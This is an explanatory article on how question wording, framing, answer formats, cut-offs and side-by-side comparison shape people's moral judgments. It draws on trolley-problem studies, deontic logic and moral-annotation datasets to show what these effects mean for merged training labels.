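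Judgments of blame and wrongness diverge when an act turns out differently from what the agent intended. Cushman (2008) varied what an agent wanted, what she believed would happen and whether harm occurred. According to Malle, the outcome affected blame more than it affected judgments of wrongness or permissibility. For example, if two people each try to poison a colleague but one picks up the sugar by mistake, both have done something wrong, but people would tend to blame the successful poisoner more. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal describe Cushman's results the opposite way, saying that harm mattered more for wrongness and intentions mattered more for blame. O'Hara and colleagues report that in Cushman's first experiment, people judged harmless acts more wrong than blameworthy only when the agent intended harm and believed the act would cause it, which fits better with Malle's description.

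However, O'Hara and colleagues found no such difference in their vignettes about a drunk driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, misses one or meets nobody. This may be because their statements applied every adjective to the behaviour. Malle notes that researchers usually ask how wrong the behaviour was but how much blame the person deserves, and people more naturally consider what someone caused when the question is about that person. Malle also cites an exception to the pattern, a study by Kneer and Machery (2019) in which good or bad luck had similar, modest effects on ratings of wrongness and blame, and a smaller effect on permissibility.

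Other facts about a case can also change people's answers to one moral question but not another. In an experiment by Linke (2012), which Malle describes, people judged a theft of clothes worth $1,000. Whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner affected how bad they rated the theft, but not how morally wrong they rated it. Malle also reports studies in which people granted human and machine agents different justifications for the same decision. These justifications affected how much people blamed the agent, but not what they said the agent should do.

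People also give different reasons when the term changes. In a trolley experiment, participants who had judged whether hitting the switch was permissible mostly explained their verdicts by mentioning good or bad consequences. Those who had judged whether it was morally wrong relied less on consequences and more on norms and the agent's state of mind. Although only the second group had learned what the agent decided, the comparison suggests that "permissible" and "morally wrong" can lead people to focus on different parts of the same case. This did not seem to happen with "forbid" and "allow" in Holleman's research.

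"Would you do it?" differs most from the other questions because it asks people to predict their own behavior. Malle cites Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) among the studies in which such questions produced different results from moral judgments. A person may believe she ought to push the man off the footbridge but know she couldn't bring herself to do it, so a developer who wants moral judgments should not treat her prediction as one.

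### What the terms logically imply

Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, defines its basic terms by means of one another. Write O(A) for "A ought to be done". Then

A is forbidden = O(not-A)

A is permissible = not O(not-A)

Standard systems also hold that if an act ought to be done, it is permissible. The reverse doesn't follow, because an act can be permissible without being required. If "wrong" means the same as "forbidden", there are three possible views of hitting the switch in the trolley case:

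| View of hitting the switch | Is it wrong? | Is it permissible? | Ought she to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | No | Yes | Yes |
| Optional | No | Yes | No |
| Forbidden | Yes | No | No |

"Not wrong" and "permissible" match in this table, but "ought to be done" is stricter. A "no" in the last column is ambiguous because it can mean either that she ought not to hit the switch or that the choice is up to her. The "Neither" option on Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's scale lets people express the second view.

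In ordinary speech, even "not wrong" and "permissible" can differ in meaning. Malle points out that an act forbidden by a general rule may not be morally wrong in a particular case if there is a good reason for it. Conversely, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal observe that people may think it wrong to cheat on a spouse, although most Western societies do not punish it by law. The terms are equivalent only if the rater applies the same norms to both, and a one-line question seldom specifies which norms to use.

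People's answers sometimes break the rules of the logic. In the trolley experiment that Malle reports, 65% of one group called hitting the switch permissible, and 49% of the other called it morally wrong. These shares add up to 114%, so if the two groups had held the same views, at least 14% of people would have called it both. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal report that Gold and colleagues found more people who thought the trolley should be diverted than who thought diverting it was permissible. This breaks the standard rules, under which anyone who thinks the trolley should be diverted should also find diverting it permissible.

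Yet such answers need not be careless. Someone may think killing one person and letting five die are both forbidden, and still say the agent should hit the switch because it is the lesser evil. She is using "permissible" to judge each option against a moral rule and "should" to compare the two. This could also explain why "should" produced more favourable answers than "permissible" in Gold and colleagues' trolley case but harsher ratings than the other terms in Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's dilemmas. People who think an act is optional will hesitate to say the agent should do it, while people who think every option is forbidden may still say the agent should do it. The difference between the two terms would then depend on how many people hold each view.

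### How merging datasets creates false contradictions

The questions put to annotators vary across moral datasets. ETHICS asked workers whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as she did. MM-SCALE annotators rated how acceptable an act was, and those for *Moral Safety in LLMs* chose the better of two actions. A developer who wants more training data might convert all of these answers into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and pool them, even though the questions differed.

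Suppose that 100 people judge the trolley case and never change their minds. Thirty think the agent is required to hit the switch, 35 think it is optional, and 35 think it is forbidden. For one dataset, they are asked whether hitting the switch is permissible, and 65 say yes. For another, they are asked whether the agent should hit it, and only 30 say yes. When the answers are converted to labels, the majority label for the same act is "acceptable" in the first dataset and "unacceptable" in the second.

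The 35 people who consider the act optional also seem to contradict themselves, because they said yes to one question and no to the other. That 35% is two and a half times the 14% of verdicts that people reversed when they judged the same dilemmas again after a week. The two converted labels match for 65% of people. Chance agreement is 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.70, or 44%, so Cohen's kappa is (0.65 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.38. A developer would probably take this kappa as a sign of unreliable raters, although all of them were consistent.

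Adding raters would not solve the problem, because 10,000 people with the same mix of views would produce the same two conflicting majorities, only with more statistical certainty. A model given only the vignette and the converted label could not learn why the same act was labeled acceptable in one dataset and unacceptable in the other.

Keeping the original question with each label avoids the contradiction, because the model can then learn a separate answer to each question. Only some answers to one question can be converted into answers to the other. Under deontic logic, the 30 people who said the agent should hit the switch must also consider it permissible, although someone choosing the lesser evil might not. The other 70 said no, and that answer doesn't show which 35 would forbid the act and which 35 would leave the choice to the agent.

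## Does describing the same case differently change the verdict?

Describing the same case in different words changes some people's verdicts. This is called a framing effect if the facts are the same in both descriptions. The average effect in published studies is moderate, but it is small after a correction for unpublished results, and it varies widely from case to case.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people hypothetical dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read versions worded in terms of killing and half read versions worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers. In the trolley case, more people agreed with diverting the trolley when the text described this as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one. A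 second study varied the order of the dilemmas, which affected answers in a series built from a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's (1981) disease problem, which McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) reproduce in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. Participants chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that 200 people would be saved under Program A, while Program B had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. A and C look like the same program, but 72% of the first group favoured A and 22% of the second favoured C.

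### What a difference between groups can show

The gap between 72% and 22% might suggest that the wording would change the answers of 50% of people. But nobody in the experiment answered both versions, and 50% is only the minimum. If a share a of people say yes to one version and a share b say yes to the other, then

minimum share who would change = |a − b|

maximum share who would change = the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b

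In the disease problem, at most 94% of people would change their choice with the wording. That would happen if 72% favoured the certain program only when the text mentions lives saved, 22% favoured it only when the text mentions deaths, and 6% chose the gamble both times. This is unlikely, but it is consistent with the group percentages.

Opposite changes occur in real data. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) includes an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) on a dilemma in which the agent can save a group of people by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% thought the agent was obligated to shoot when the agent was "you", and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. A pooled sample with equal numbers of each would have given 27.5% and 31%, a difference of 3.5 points, even though at least 30% of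 its members would have answered the two versions differently.

### How large the effects are

Demaree-Cotton wrote her review in reply to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to be justified without independent support. For each published effect, she subtracted the difference between the groups from 100% and treated the result as the probability that a person would have given the same verdict under the other frame. For example, Haidt and Baron (1996) asked people to rate a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling, in one story to a stranger and in another to a friend. 88% of participants rated the lie to the friend as worse when they read about the stranger first, compared with 66% when they read about the friend first. The difference is 22 points, so Demaree-Cotton counts 78% as unaffected. Her average across 30 effects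 is 79.8%.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups doesn't give the probability that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's verdict. By the formula above, at most about 80% of people would have kept their verdict under the other frame, and the share is lower if the frame shifts some people one way and others the opposite way.

Demaree-Cotton's average leaves out 12 comparisons in which the researchers found no significant effect. Including them at the differences listed in the review would lower the average difference from 20 points to about 16. She also excluded Petrinovich and O'Neill's study and the disease problem because they asked people to choose an option, not to evaluate it morally. Of the 30 effects in the average, 26 come from changing the order of cases and four from replacing "you" with a named character, so the average is good evidence about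 order but very weak evidence about paraphrasing.

A meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive description of a moral scenario, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. Unlike Demaree-Cotton, they counted choices about how other people are treated as moral judgments. In studies that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If opinion is evenly divided and ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves the share of yes answers from about 40% to 60%, a 20-point difference that happens to match Demaree-Cotton's average.

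The true average is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and many results were at the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that studies with weaker results went unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the distribution symmetrical, the average fell to 0.22, or about 9 points on the same assumptions. This correction is rough because small studies may also have used wordings with stronger effects.

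The effects also varied far more than chance would explain. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies that about 95% of true effects lie between −0.1 and 1.1, where a negative value means the wording had the opposite of its usual effect. As with the forbid-allow asymmetry, no fixed correction would remove the effect from a set of labels.

Framing effects have replicated better than many findings in psychology. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts them with priming, the supposed influence of subtle cues on behaviour, which has failed a series of replications. But framing effects are smaller on average than the disease problem first suggested. Its original gap of 50 points corresponds to about 1.2 standard deviations, while published studies using the unmodified problem average 0.55 and other scenarios average 0.46. Online and laboratory studies produced almost identical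 effects, so the result probably applies to online annotators too.

Hiring experts may not reduce framing or order effects. In the scenarios Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested, these effects were no smaller even among philosophers with expertise on the issues in question.

The effect of framing on everyday cases, such as the break-in, is less clear. Demaree-Cotton expects it to be smaller because, outside ethics, framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes, and because most moral framing studies use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.43 for scenarios without lives at stake and 0.51 for those with lives at stake, but the difference was not significant. This is only weak evidence against her prediction, since a case can be difficult even when nobody's life is at risk.

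### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

Demaree-Cotton suggests that 80% reliability is enough to justify an intuition unless there is evidence against it. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, replies that the 80% figure measures consistency rather than accuracy. He also finds it surprising that an irrelevant change can affect as many as 20% of verdicts, especially since framing is only one of many possible distortions.

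Suppose exactly 20% of people change their verdict between two equivalent versions of a case. Each of them must be wrong once, so at least 10% of verdicts across both versions are wrong. The other 80% may be right both times or wrong both times, so accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. A framing experiment can therefore put only an upper limit on the accuracy of labels.

Andow mainly argues that framing can change how strongly people hold a view even if their verdict stays the same. This matters in philosophy because people often have to weigh conflicting intuitions. He cites an experiment by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in which the order of the cases changed average ratings by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations. In a version of the trolley problem with a trapdoor, the average rating on a six-point scale was 3.24 when participants started with the most acceptable case and 2.12 when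 they started with the least acceptable one. The order also seems to have changed some verdicts, even though both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5. According to Demaree-Cotton's table, the share who said the agent shouldn't open the trapdoor rose from 52% to 80%, so at least 28% of people would have changed sides. These figures are imprecise because each order had only 25 participants.

Andow suggests that philosophers could rely on their verdicts and ignore how strong their intuitions feel. Yes-or-no labels already leave out that strength. But a different description can still flip the label when a judgment is weak, because a small shift is enough to move it across the midpoint.

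### Giving both versions to the same person

Researchers have to show each person both versions to find out how many people change their verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing groups cannot, on its own, accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect within the same people and concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

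Such studies are uncommon. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that used this design, with an average effect of 0.67. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.50 from separate groups, because it is the average change divided by the spread of people's changes, not by the spread of their ratings. The same average change would produce both figures if people's ratings of the two versions had equal spread and a correlation of 0.72.

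Parallel versions of a case can also be used to measure how consistently people rate equivalent cases. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. On the six-point scale, the two ratings in a pair could differ by 0 to 5 points, so the differences across all five pairs could total up to 25. In the first round, 62% of paired ratings differed, and the average total was 5.16. That is about one point per pair, or 1.7 points among the pairs that differed.

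Some of this inconsistency may not come from the wording. Absolute differences include every change in a rating, whatever its cause, and in the retest study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, about half of the ratings changed after a week with almost no rewording. Ratings of identical cases would probably change less within a single session, but some would still change. A fair test therefore needs a control group that judges the same version twice.

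The comparison with this group can be made exact for yes-or-no answers. Let p be the probability that a person says "wrong" to version A, and q the probability that she says it to version B. If her answers are independent, the chance of conflicting answers is

one answer to each version: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

two answers to the same version, averaged over A and B: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p − q)². The extra conflict caused by rewording is the average of this square across people. Because squares can't be negative, opposite changes don't cancel out in this average, as they do in a comparison between groups, which measures the average of p − q.

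The extra conflict also helps answer a question that Demaree-Cotton leaves open. A 20-point framing effect could mean that everyone is somewhat susceptible, or that a fifth of people are completely susceptible and the rest are immune. Suppose 60% say "wrong" to version A and 40% to version B:

| Who is susceptible | Conflict, same version twice | Conflict, one of each | Extra conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
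| Everyone, with a probability of "wrong" that falls from 60% to 40% | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| One person in five, who switches completely | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

In the first row, people would contradict themselves almost as often if the wording stayed the same. The calculation becomes less accurate if participants remember and repeat their first answer, so researchers need to separate the two versions with other cases or a delay.

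### Checking whether two versions describe the same case

A low consistency score is evidence of unreliable judgment only if both versions describe the same case. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the case stays the same when "John" becomes "you", because participants know their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but not John's. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) found that 65% of participants considered it permissible to divert the trolley when the agent was "you", compared with 90% when it was John. Some of that difference could be a reasonable response to different information.

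McDonald and colleagues required both versions of a scenario to have the same expected value, such as the same average number of survivors. Equal expected value is necessary for two cases to be the same, but not sufficient. Programs A and B in the disease problem both save 200 people on average, but one is certain and the other is a gamble.

On a stricter check, the two versions differ in what they state and leave out. Program A's description mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, and Program C's mentions the 400 who will die but not the other 200. But the descriptions of the gambles account for all 600. A reader might therefore take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400.

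Suppose a reader thinks each of the 400 people missing from Program A's description has a 10% chance of surviving. She would expect 240 survivors, more than the 200 expected from the gamble. If she also thinks each of the 200 people missing from Program C's description has a 10% chance of dying, she would expect 180 survivors, fewer than from the gamble. Choosing A in one version and D in the other would then be consistent with trying to save as many people as possible. The instruction to treat the estimates as exact makes this interpretation less natural but doesn't rule it out.

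Researchers can test for this misunderstanding by adding the missing half to both versions, so that each program accounts for all 600 people, and then asking participants how many they expect to survive. If people who give the same number for A and C still choose differently, misreading the outcomes cannot explain the framing effect. McDonald and colleagues accept that such doubts need checking case by case, but point out that if truly equivalent frames changed people's judgments, those judgments would still be unreliable.

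Everyday labels for an act need the same check. "I broke into a building" and "I forced my way into a building" seem to describe the same act, but "forced" may suggest a smashed door or a guard pushed aside. An annotator who judges the second more harshly may be responding to damage or violence she inferred from the verb. If both versions state that the narrator climbed through an unlocked window and damaged nothing, any remaining difference between her verdicts is much better evidence that the wording itself affected them.

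## What changes when people answer yes or no instead of using a scale?

A yes-or-no label records whether someone judged an act bad enough to call wrong, and people set that threshold at different levels. In a simple threshold model, each person has a graded sense of how bad an act is, x, and a personal cut-off, c. The person answers "wrong" if x is greater than c and "not wrong" otherwise.

Suppose two workers both rate the break-in at 50 on a scale of badness from 0 to 100. One calls an act wrong if it is above 40, the other only if it is above 80, so they give the break-in opposite labels. If they also both rate four other acts at 10, 30, 70 and 90, the stricter worker calls three of the five acts wrong and the more lenient one calls only one wrong. Their labels match on three acts, with a kappa of about 0.29, even though they rate all five identically. From a single "not wrong" label,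 a developer can't tell whether a worker thinks the act is mild or has a high cut-off for the word "wrong".

### How a cut-off affects retest results

A cut-off also makes verdicts look less stable than the judgments behind them. Take the average correlation of 0.66 from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest study. Suppose that people's graded judgments follow a bell curve on both occasions, and that everyone's cut-off is at the median, so that half of them say "wrong". Then

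share of answers that change = arccos(r) / π

correlation of yes-or-no answers = 1 − 2 × share of answers that change

When the correlation between scale ratings is 0.66, 27% of yes-or-no answers change (arccos(0.66)/π = 0.850/π ≈ 0.27), and the correlation falls to 0.46. Most of the changes come from people near the cut-off between yes and no.

Only 14% of the actual ratings crossed the midpoint. Some changes involved the "Neither" option instead, and people rarely split evenly on a dilemma. If the cut-off falls where only 10% of people find the act acceptable, the model predicts that 11% of answers will change and that the correlation will be even lower, at 0.37.

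Ratings also tend to pile up near the ends of a scale, where a small change can't carry them across the middle. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, participants rated how immoral various events were from 0 to 6. The 12 events the researchers had chosen as immoral averaged 4.5, and the 10 chosen as moral averaged 0.3. Suppose half of all ratings sit at one point near the bottom of a scale and half at one point near the top. A correlation of 0.66 then means that 17% of people switch ends, compared with 27% under the bell curve. The share is even lower if some of the instability comes from small changes near either end.

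### Asking the same people both ways

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, gave 152 Chinese students the trolley and footbridge dilemmas in either Chinese or English. Each student answered yes or no to whether the act was permissible, and also rated it on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

| Footbridge dilemma | Read in Chinese | Read in English |
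|---|---|---|
| Answered yes | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Average rating | 1.44 | 2.84 |

The effect of language was small and barely significant with yes-or-no answers (φ = 0.16), but almost a full standard deviation with ratings (d = 0.95). Students who rated their English lower were also more accepting of the push, and this correlation was stronger with ratings (−0.48) than with yes-or-no answers (−0.21). Under the threshold model, the two percentages in the table imply a shift of only about half a standard deviation. But just 26 students answered yes, so this estimate is too rough to contradict the larger one from the ratings.

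The ratings also show differences among the students who said no. If everyone in the English group who said no had rated the push 1 ("forbidden"), the group's average could not have exceeded 2.33, even if everyone who said yes had chosen 7. The average was 2.84, so some students who said no must have rated the push above 1.

Students who are less sure of a language might avoid the ends of a scale, which could also explain why the language effect was so much larger on the scale than in the yes-or-no answers. That habit would raise ratings of the footbridge case, which were close to 1, but would barely affect ratings of the trolley case, which averaged 3.61. This fits the results of Geipel and colleagues, who found a language effect only in the footbridge case. The habit probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the yes-or-no answers differed in the same direction.

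### Why higher agreement can mean less information

Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, tried several answer formats with six annotators who labeled social media posts for hostility towards autistic people. In some rounds, the annotators separated explicit from implicit hostility, or remarks about autistic people from insults to disabled people in general. In other tasks, they answered a series of questions used to score each post, or chose the worse of two posts. They agreed most when they used binary labels and least when they compared posts, which also took twice as long.

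Merging categories usually raises agreement, as it did when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced five verdicts to two. Merging can't explain this result, because Rizvi converted the answers from every format to "ableist" or "not ableist" before comparing them. But Rizvi's annotators discussed their disagreements after each round, and each new round used new posts and often revised definitions. With these other changes and only six annotators, the study is weak evidence that the binary format itself caused the higher agreement.

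The annotators designed the final two-label scheme together and decided that a post needing more context would count as "not anti-autistic". Two annotators can therefore agree on this label when one finds the post harmless and the other can't tell what the writer meant. Rizvi warns that this simplification could make the labels less accurate, for example when a post is implicitly hostile but its tone is unclear.

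The threshold model gives a more general reason to be wary of high agreement. Information theory measures how much one answer reveals about another in bits, where one bit settles the result of a fair coin toss. If graded judgments follow a bell curve with a retest correlation r, the information that one judgment gives about the next is

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

At 0.66, this is 0.41 bits. For yes-or-no answers with a cut at the median, where a share d of the answers change, it is

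I = 1 + d log₂ d + (1 − d) log₂(1 − d)

With d at 27%, this is 0.16 bits. The yes-or-no answers match 73% of the time, while only about half of the ratings in the retest study stayed exactly the same. Yet the yes-or-no answers carry less than half as much information about what the person will say next time. (Rounding to seven points loses a little of the 0.41 bits, but much less than a single cut does.)

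### How people use a scale

A seven-point scale still relies on personal cut-offs, with one between each pair of neighbouring points, six in all. One rater may reserve 7 for murder while another gives it to any clear wrong, so their ratings differ even when they agree. A developer can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from her ratings and dividing the results by the spread of those ratings. But a rater may have a high average because she judges more severely, and the correction erases that real difference too.

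Describing each point in words gives raters a more uniform idea of what the numbers mean. In an experiment in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, participants gave a verdict of guilty or not guilty and rated how reasonable the act was on a labeled seven-point scale. The researchers had previously used a scale from 0 to 100, but worried that people would mostly choose answers near the two ends and make few meaningful distinctions in between. More points don't always improve agreement. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), annotators rated how certain people were in their verdicts on everyday dilemmas, and agreed more on a four-point scale (an alpha of 0.69) than on a five-point one.

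The midpoint of a scale causes particular trouble because its meaning varies between studies. On Geipel and colleagues' scale, the midpoint of 4 meant the act was permissible. In *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?*, the midpoint meant "neither acceptable nor unacceptable", and in the legal study, "evenly balanced". A developer who pools ratings from such scales would treat clearly permitting an act and declining to take sides as the same answer.

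Even when a scale's midpoint is labeled "neither", indifference and conflict can produce the same number. Someone might choose it for wearing a blue shirt because she sees no moral issue, and for smothering the crying baby because she sees terrible reasons on both sides.

Some researchers use a scale with no midpoint. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* uses six points to make people take a clear stance and to discourage them from drifting to the middle. But a person who is torn will still be torn when using such a scale. She may choose 3 today and 4 next week, and because those answers are on opposite sides of the middle, a developer would record a reversal.

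*Controversy and Group Certainty* asks for a verdict and then for one of four levels of confidence, which leaves no midpoint. The researchers liken this to a single eight-level scale. The scale measures certainty but not how bad an act is. People can be as certain that missing a lunch date is slightly wrong as that murder is gravely wrong, and both judgments would be at the same end of the scale.

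Another way to find people who reject both sides is to offer them more options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) presented moral dilemmas with the two original choices in one experiment and added compromise and reframed alternatives in another. Anyone who picks an added option would have to choose between two answers they like less in the binary version.

### Turning ratings into labels

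When a developer converts scale ratings to yes-or-no labels, the developer sets the cut-off that each rater would have set when answering yes or no. *MM-SCALE* scores each of 21,977 scenarios by averaging three ratings on a five-point scale. For one test, the researchers count scores below 2.5 as low acceptability, which covers 22% of the scenarios. Raising the cut-off to 3.5 would add the 4,499 scenarios whose scores round to 3 and bring the share to 42%, so about a fifth of the labels depend on which of these cut-offs the researchers choose.

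The disgust study used a much stricter cut-off, counting every rating other than 0 as a judgment that the event was immoral, so a 1 and a 6 became the same answer.

*MoralBench* (2024) combines the two formats in one score. It asks a language model whether it agrees with a moral statement, then scores the answer using H, people's average rating of that statement on a scale from 0 to 5. Agreeing earns H points and disagreeing earns 5 − H. If H is 4.5, agreeing earns 4.5 points and disagreeing earns 0.5. If H is 2.6, the two answers earn 2.6 and 2.4, so the model loses little by choosing the less popular one. However, an H near 2.5 may come from people who all have weak views or from two groups with strong, opposing views. The scoring also treats 2.5 as the exact point where people switch from disagreeing to agreeing, although nobody asked them the yes-or-no question.

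### Does wrongness come in degrees?

A yes-or-no label could be a crude measurement or the correct form of answer, depending partly on what wrongness is. Some Stoics held that all moral wrongs are equal. Some philosophers today might similarly argue that an act is either permitted or not, so it can't be more or less wrong. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, concedes this about the word "wrong" but argues that one act can be more *seriously* wrong than another. Murder, for example, is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch. He compares wrongness to being over six feet tall, which a person either is or isn't, although one person can be further over six feet than another.

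*Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way* (Sinhababu, 2018) argues that rightness and wrongness come in degrees. In its example, Betsy promises to watch a film with a friend but plays video games instead. This is wrong, but keeping the promise and then blowing up the cinema would be far worse. A yes-or-no answer separates breaking the promise from keeping it, but both wrong acts get the same answer, even though the moral gap between them is much larger.

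Sinhababu still keeps the plain word "right", but he thinks its cut-off can shift with context, as it does for "tall". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. Giving 40% of one's income to charity seems right compared with what most people give, but less clearly right when the alternative is to give 50% and go without a few trivial comforts. If he is correct, a rater could change her label between sessions because she has a different alternative in mind, even though her view of the act is the same.

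The two workers see the break-in the same way but label it differently. If wrongness has a fixed boundary, at least one of them has put it in the wrong place. On Sinhababu's account, both may be right relative to different alternatives. Alastair Norcross takes a more radical position, which McElwee (2022) assesses in *Right and Wrong*. Norcross holds that fundamental moral verdicts only rank the available acts by the goodness of their consequences, so neither worker's label would be a fundamental moral fact. *Degrees and Demands*, a reply to Norcross, maintains that morality does make demands, but sometimes in degrees.

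Hurka's account also raises a problem for the threshold model, which assumes that an act near the cut-off is only mildly wrong. He compares two acts. The first violates a duty of strength 10 while fulfilling one of strength 6, and the second violates a duty of strength 6 while fulfilling one of strength 1. If seriousness is the gap between the duties, the second act is worse, by 5 to 4. If it depends only on the duty violated, the first is worse, by 10 to 6. Hurka favours using the gap for failures to do good, such as saving six people when one should have saved ten. For killing, he leans towards using the strength of the violated duty, because pushing a man off a bridge seems hardly less serious when it saves five others.

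A person could therefore be almost undecided about whether the push is wrong and still think that, if it is, it is gravely wrong. If she changes her mind, her rating might jump across the scale. The bell-curve model predicts an average reversal of about one standard deviation, so 2 points if the standard deviation of the ratings is 2. In the retest study, the average was 3.56 points. Some of the difference arises because the researchers didn't count moves onto the midpoint, which tend to be short, and careless answers can also produce long jumps. But the figure is a reason to doubt that most people who reverse a verdict on a dilemma start out very close to the midpoint.

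## Do people judge cases differently when they see them side by side?

People sometimes rank two acts differently when they see them together than when they judge each alone. Judging one case without seeing the other is called separate evaluation, and judging them side by side is called joint evaluation. This matters for AI because some labels are ratings of single items, while others are choices between two.

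### Features that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the new-looking dictionary tended to offer more, although this difference was not quite significant.

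Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries therefore has little effect on the price when a student sees only one dictionary. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other, so the number affects the price more. If its effect outweighs that of the torn cover, the order of the prices reverses.

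If this account is right, the reversal should disappear when people learn how to judge the difficult feature. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a test in which 202 students priced two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Some students learned only that less distortion is better, while others also learned the range of distortion on the market.

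| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Average offer: less distortion, 5 discs | Average offer: more distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| The range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| The range on the market | Alone | $222 | $177 |

With the range in hand, students who saw one player valued it much as the students who saw both did.

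Seeing cases side by side can shrink the difference between judgments without reversing their order. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated a study in which people offered salaries to two programmers, one with better grades and one with more experience in an unfamiliar programming language. Offers differed by about half a standard deviation when each person saw only one candidate (g = 0.47), and hardly at all when they saw both (g = 0.05).

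### Which killing is worse?

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, applied this method to sacrificial dilemmas in six studies with 719 participants. They compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. It is easy to react to how someone is killed, but harder to judge how good it is to save a certain number of lives without another number for comparison. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act alone, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw both. The researchers found this reversal both between groups and within the same people.

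A conference poster from the same project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), gives average ratings from 305 people who judged six pairs of dilemmas. Higher ratings mean participants considered the act more right.

| How participants saw the acts | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
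| Alone | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Together | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Participants rated the indirect killing 1.19 points higher in separate evaluation, and the direct killing 0.09 points higher in joint evaluation. The reversal was statistically significant, but this shows only that the gap changed between the two conditions. It doesn't show that the 0.09-point gap differs from zero. That gap is only about 3% of the standard deviation of the ratings, so participants in joint evaluation rated the two acts almost equally.

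Li and Hsee point out in *Beyond preference reversal* (2019) that a reversal alone can't show whether one feature gained influence in the comparison, the other lost it, or both. In the poster's results, the rating of the direct killing rose by 0.46 points and that of the indirect killing fell by 0.82. Saving five people may look less impressive next to saving a hundred.

The other two reversals in the 2024 paper involve a task called matching. Participants see both acts with one number missing, and fill in the number of lives that would make the acts equally right. Suppose someone writes that directly killing one person to save 20 is as right as indirectly killing one to save 5. Her answer implies that the direct killing is more right if it saves 100. The poster reports how often participants favoured the direct killing, either openly or by implication:

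| Participants | Task compared with matching | Favoured direct killing in that task | Favoured direct killing in matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, in separate groups | Choosing the more right act | 60% | 92% |
| 93, in separate groups | Rating both acts | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students, about two weeks apart | Choosing or rating | 53% | 86% |

The same students' preferences therefore changed with the task in at least a third of the pairs. Students who said they trusted their intuitions more were somewhat more likely to reverse their preferences (a correlation of 0.24). But most answers favoured the direct killing in every task, and matching only made that majority larger. Matching may exaggerate support for the killing, because someone who thinks that no number of lives could make the acts equal has no natural answer. If she writes 50 to finish the task, the researchers will count her as favouring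 the direct killing.

Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) found in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?* that the task also affected which act people more strongly believed to be forbidden, permissible or required. Matching again produced more utilitarian answers than choosing or rating did.

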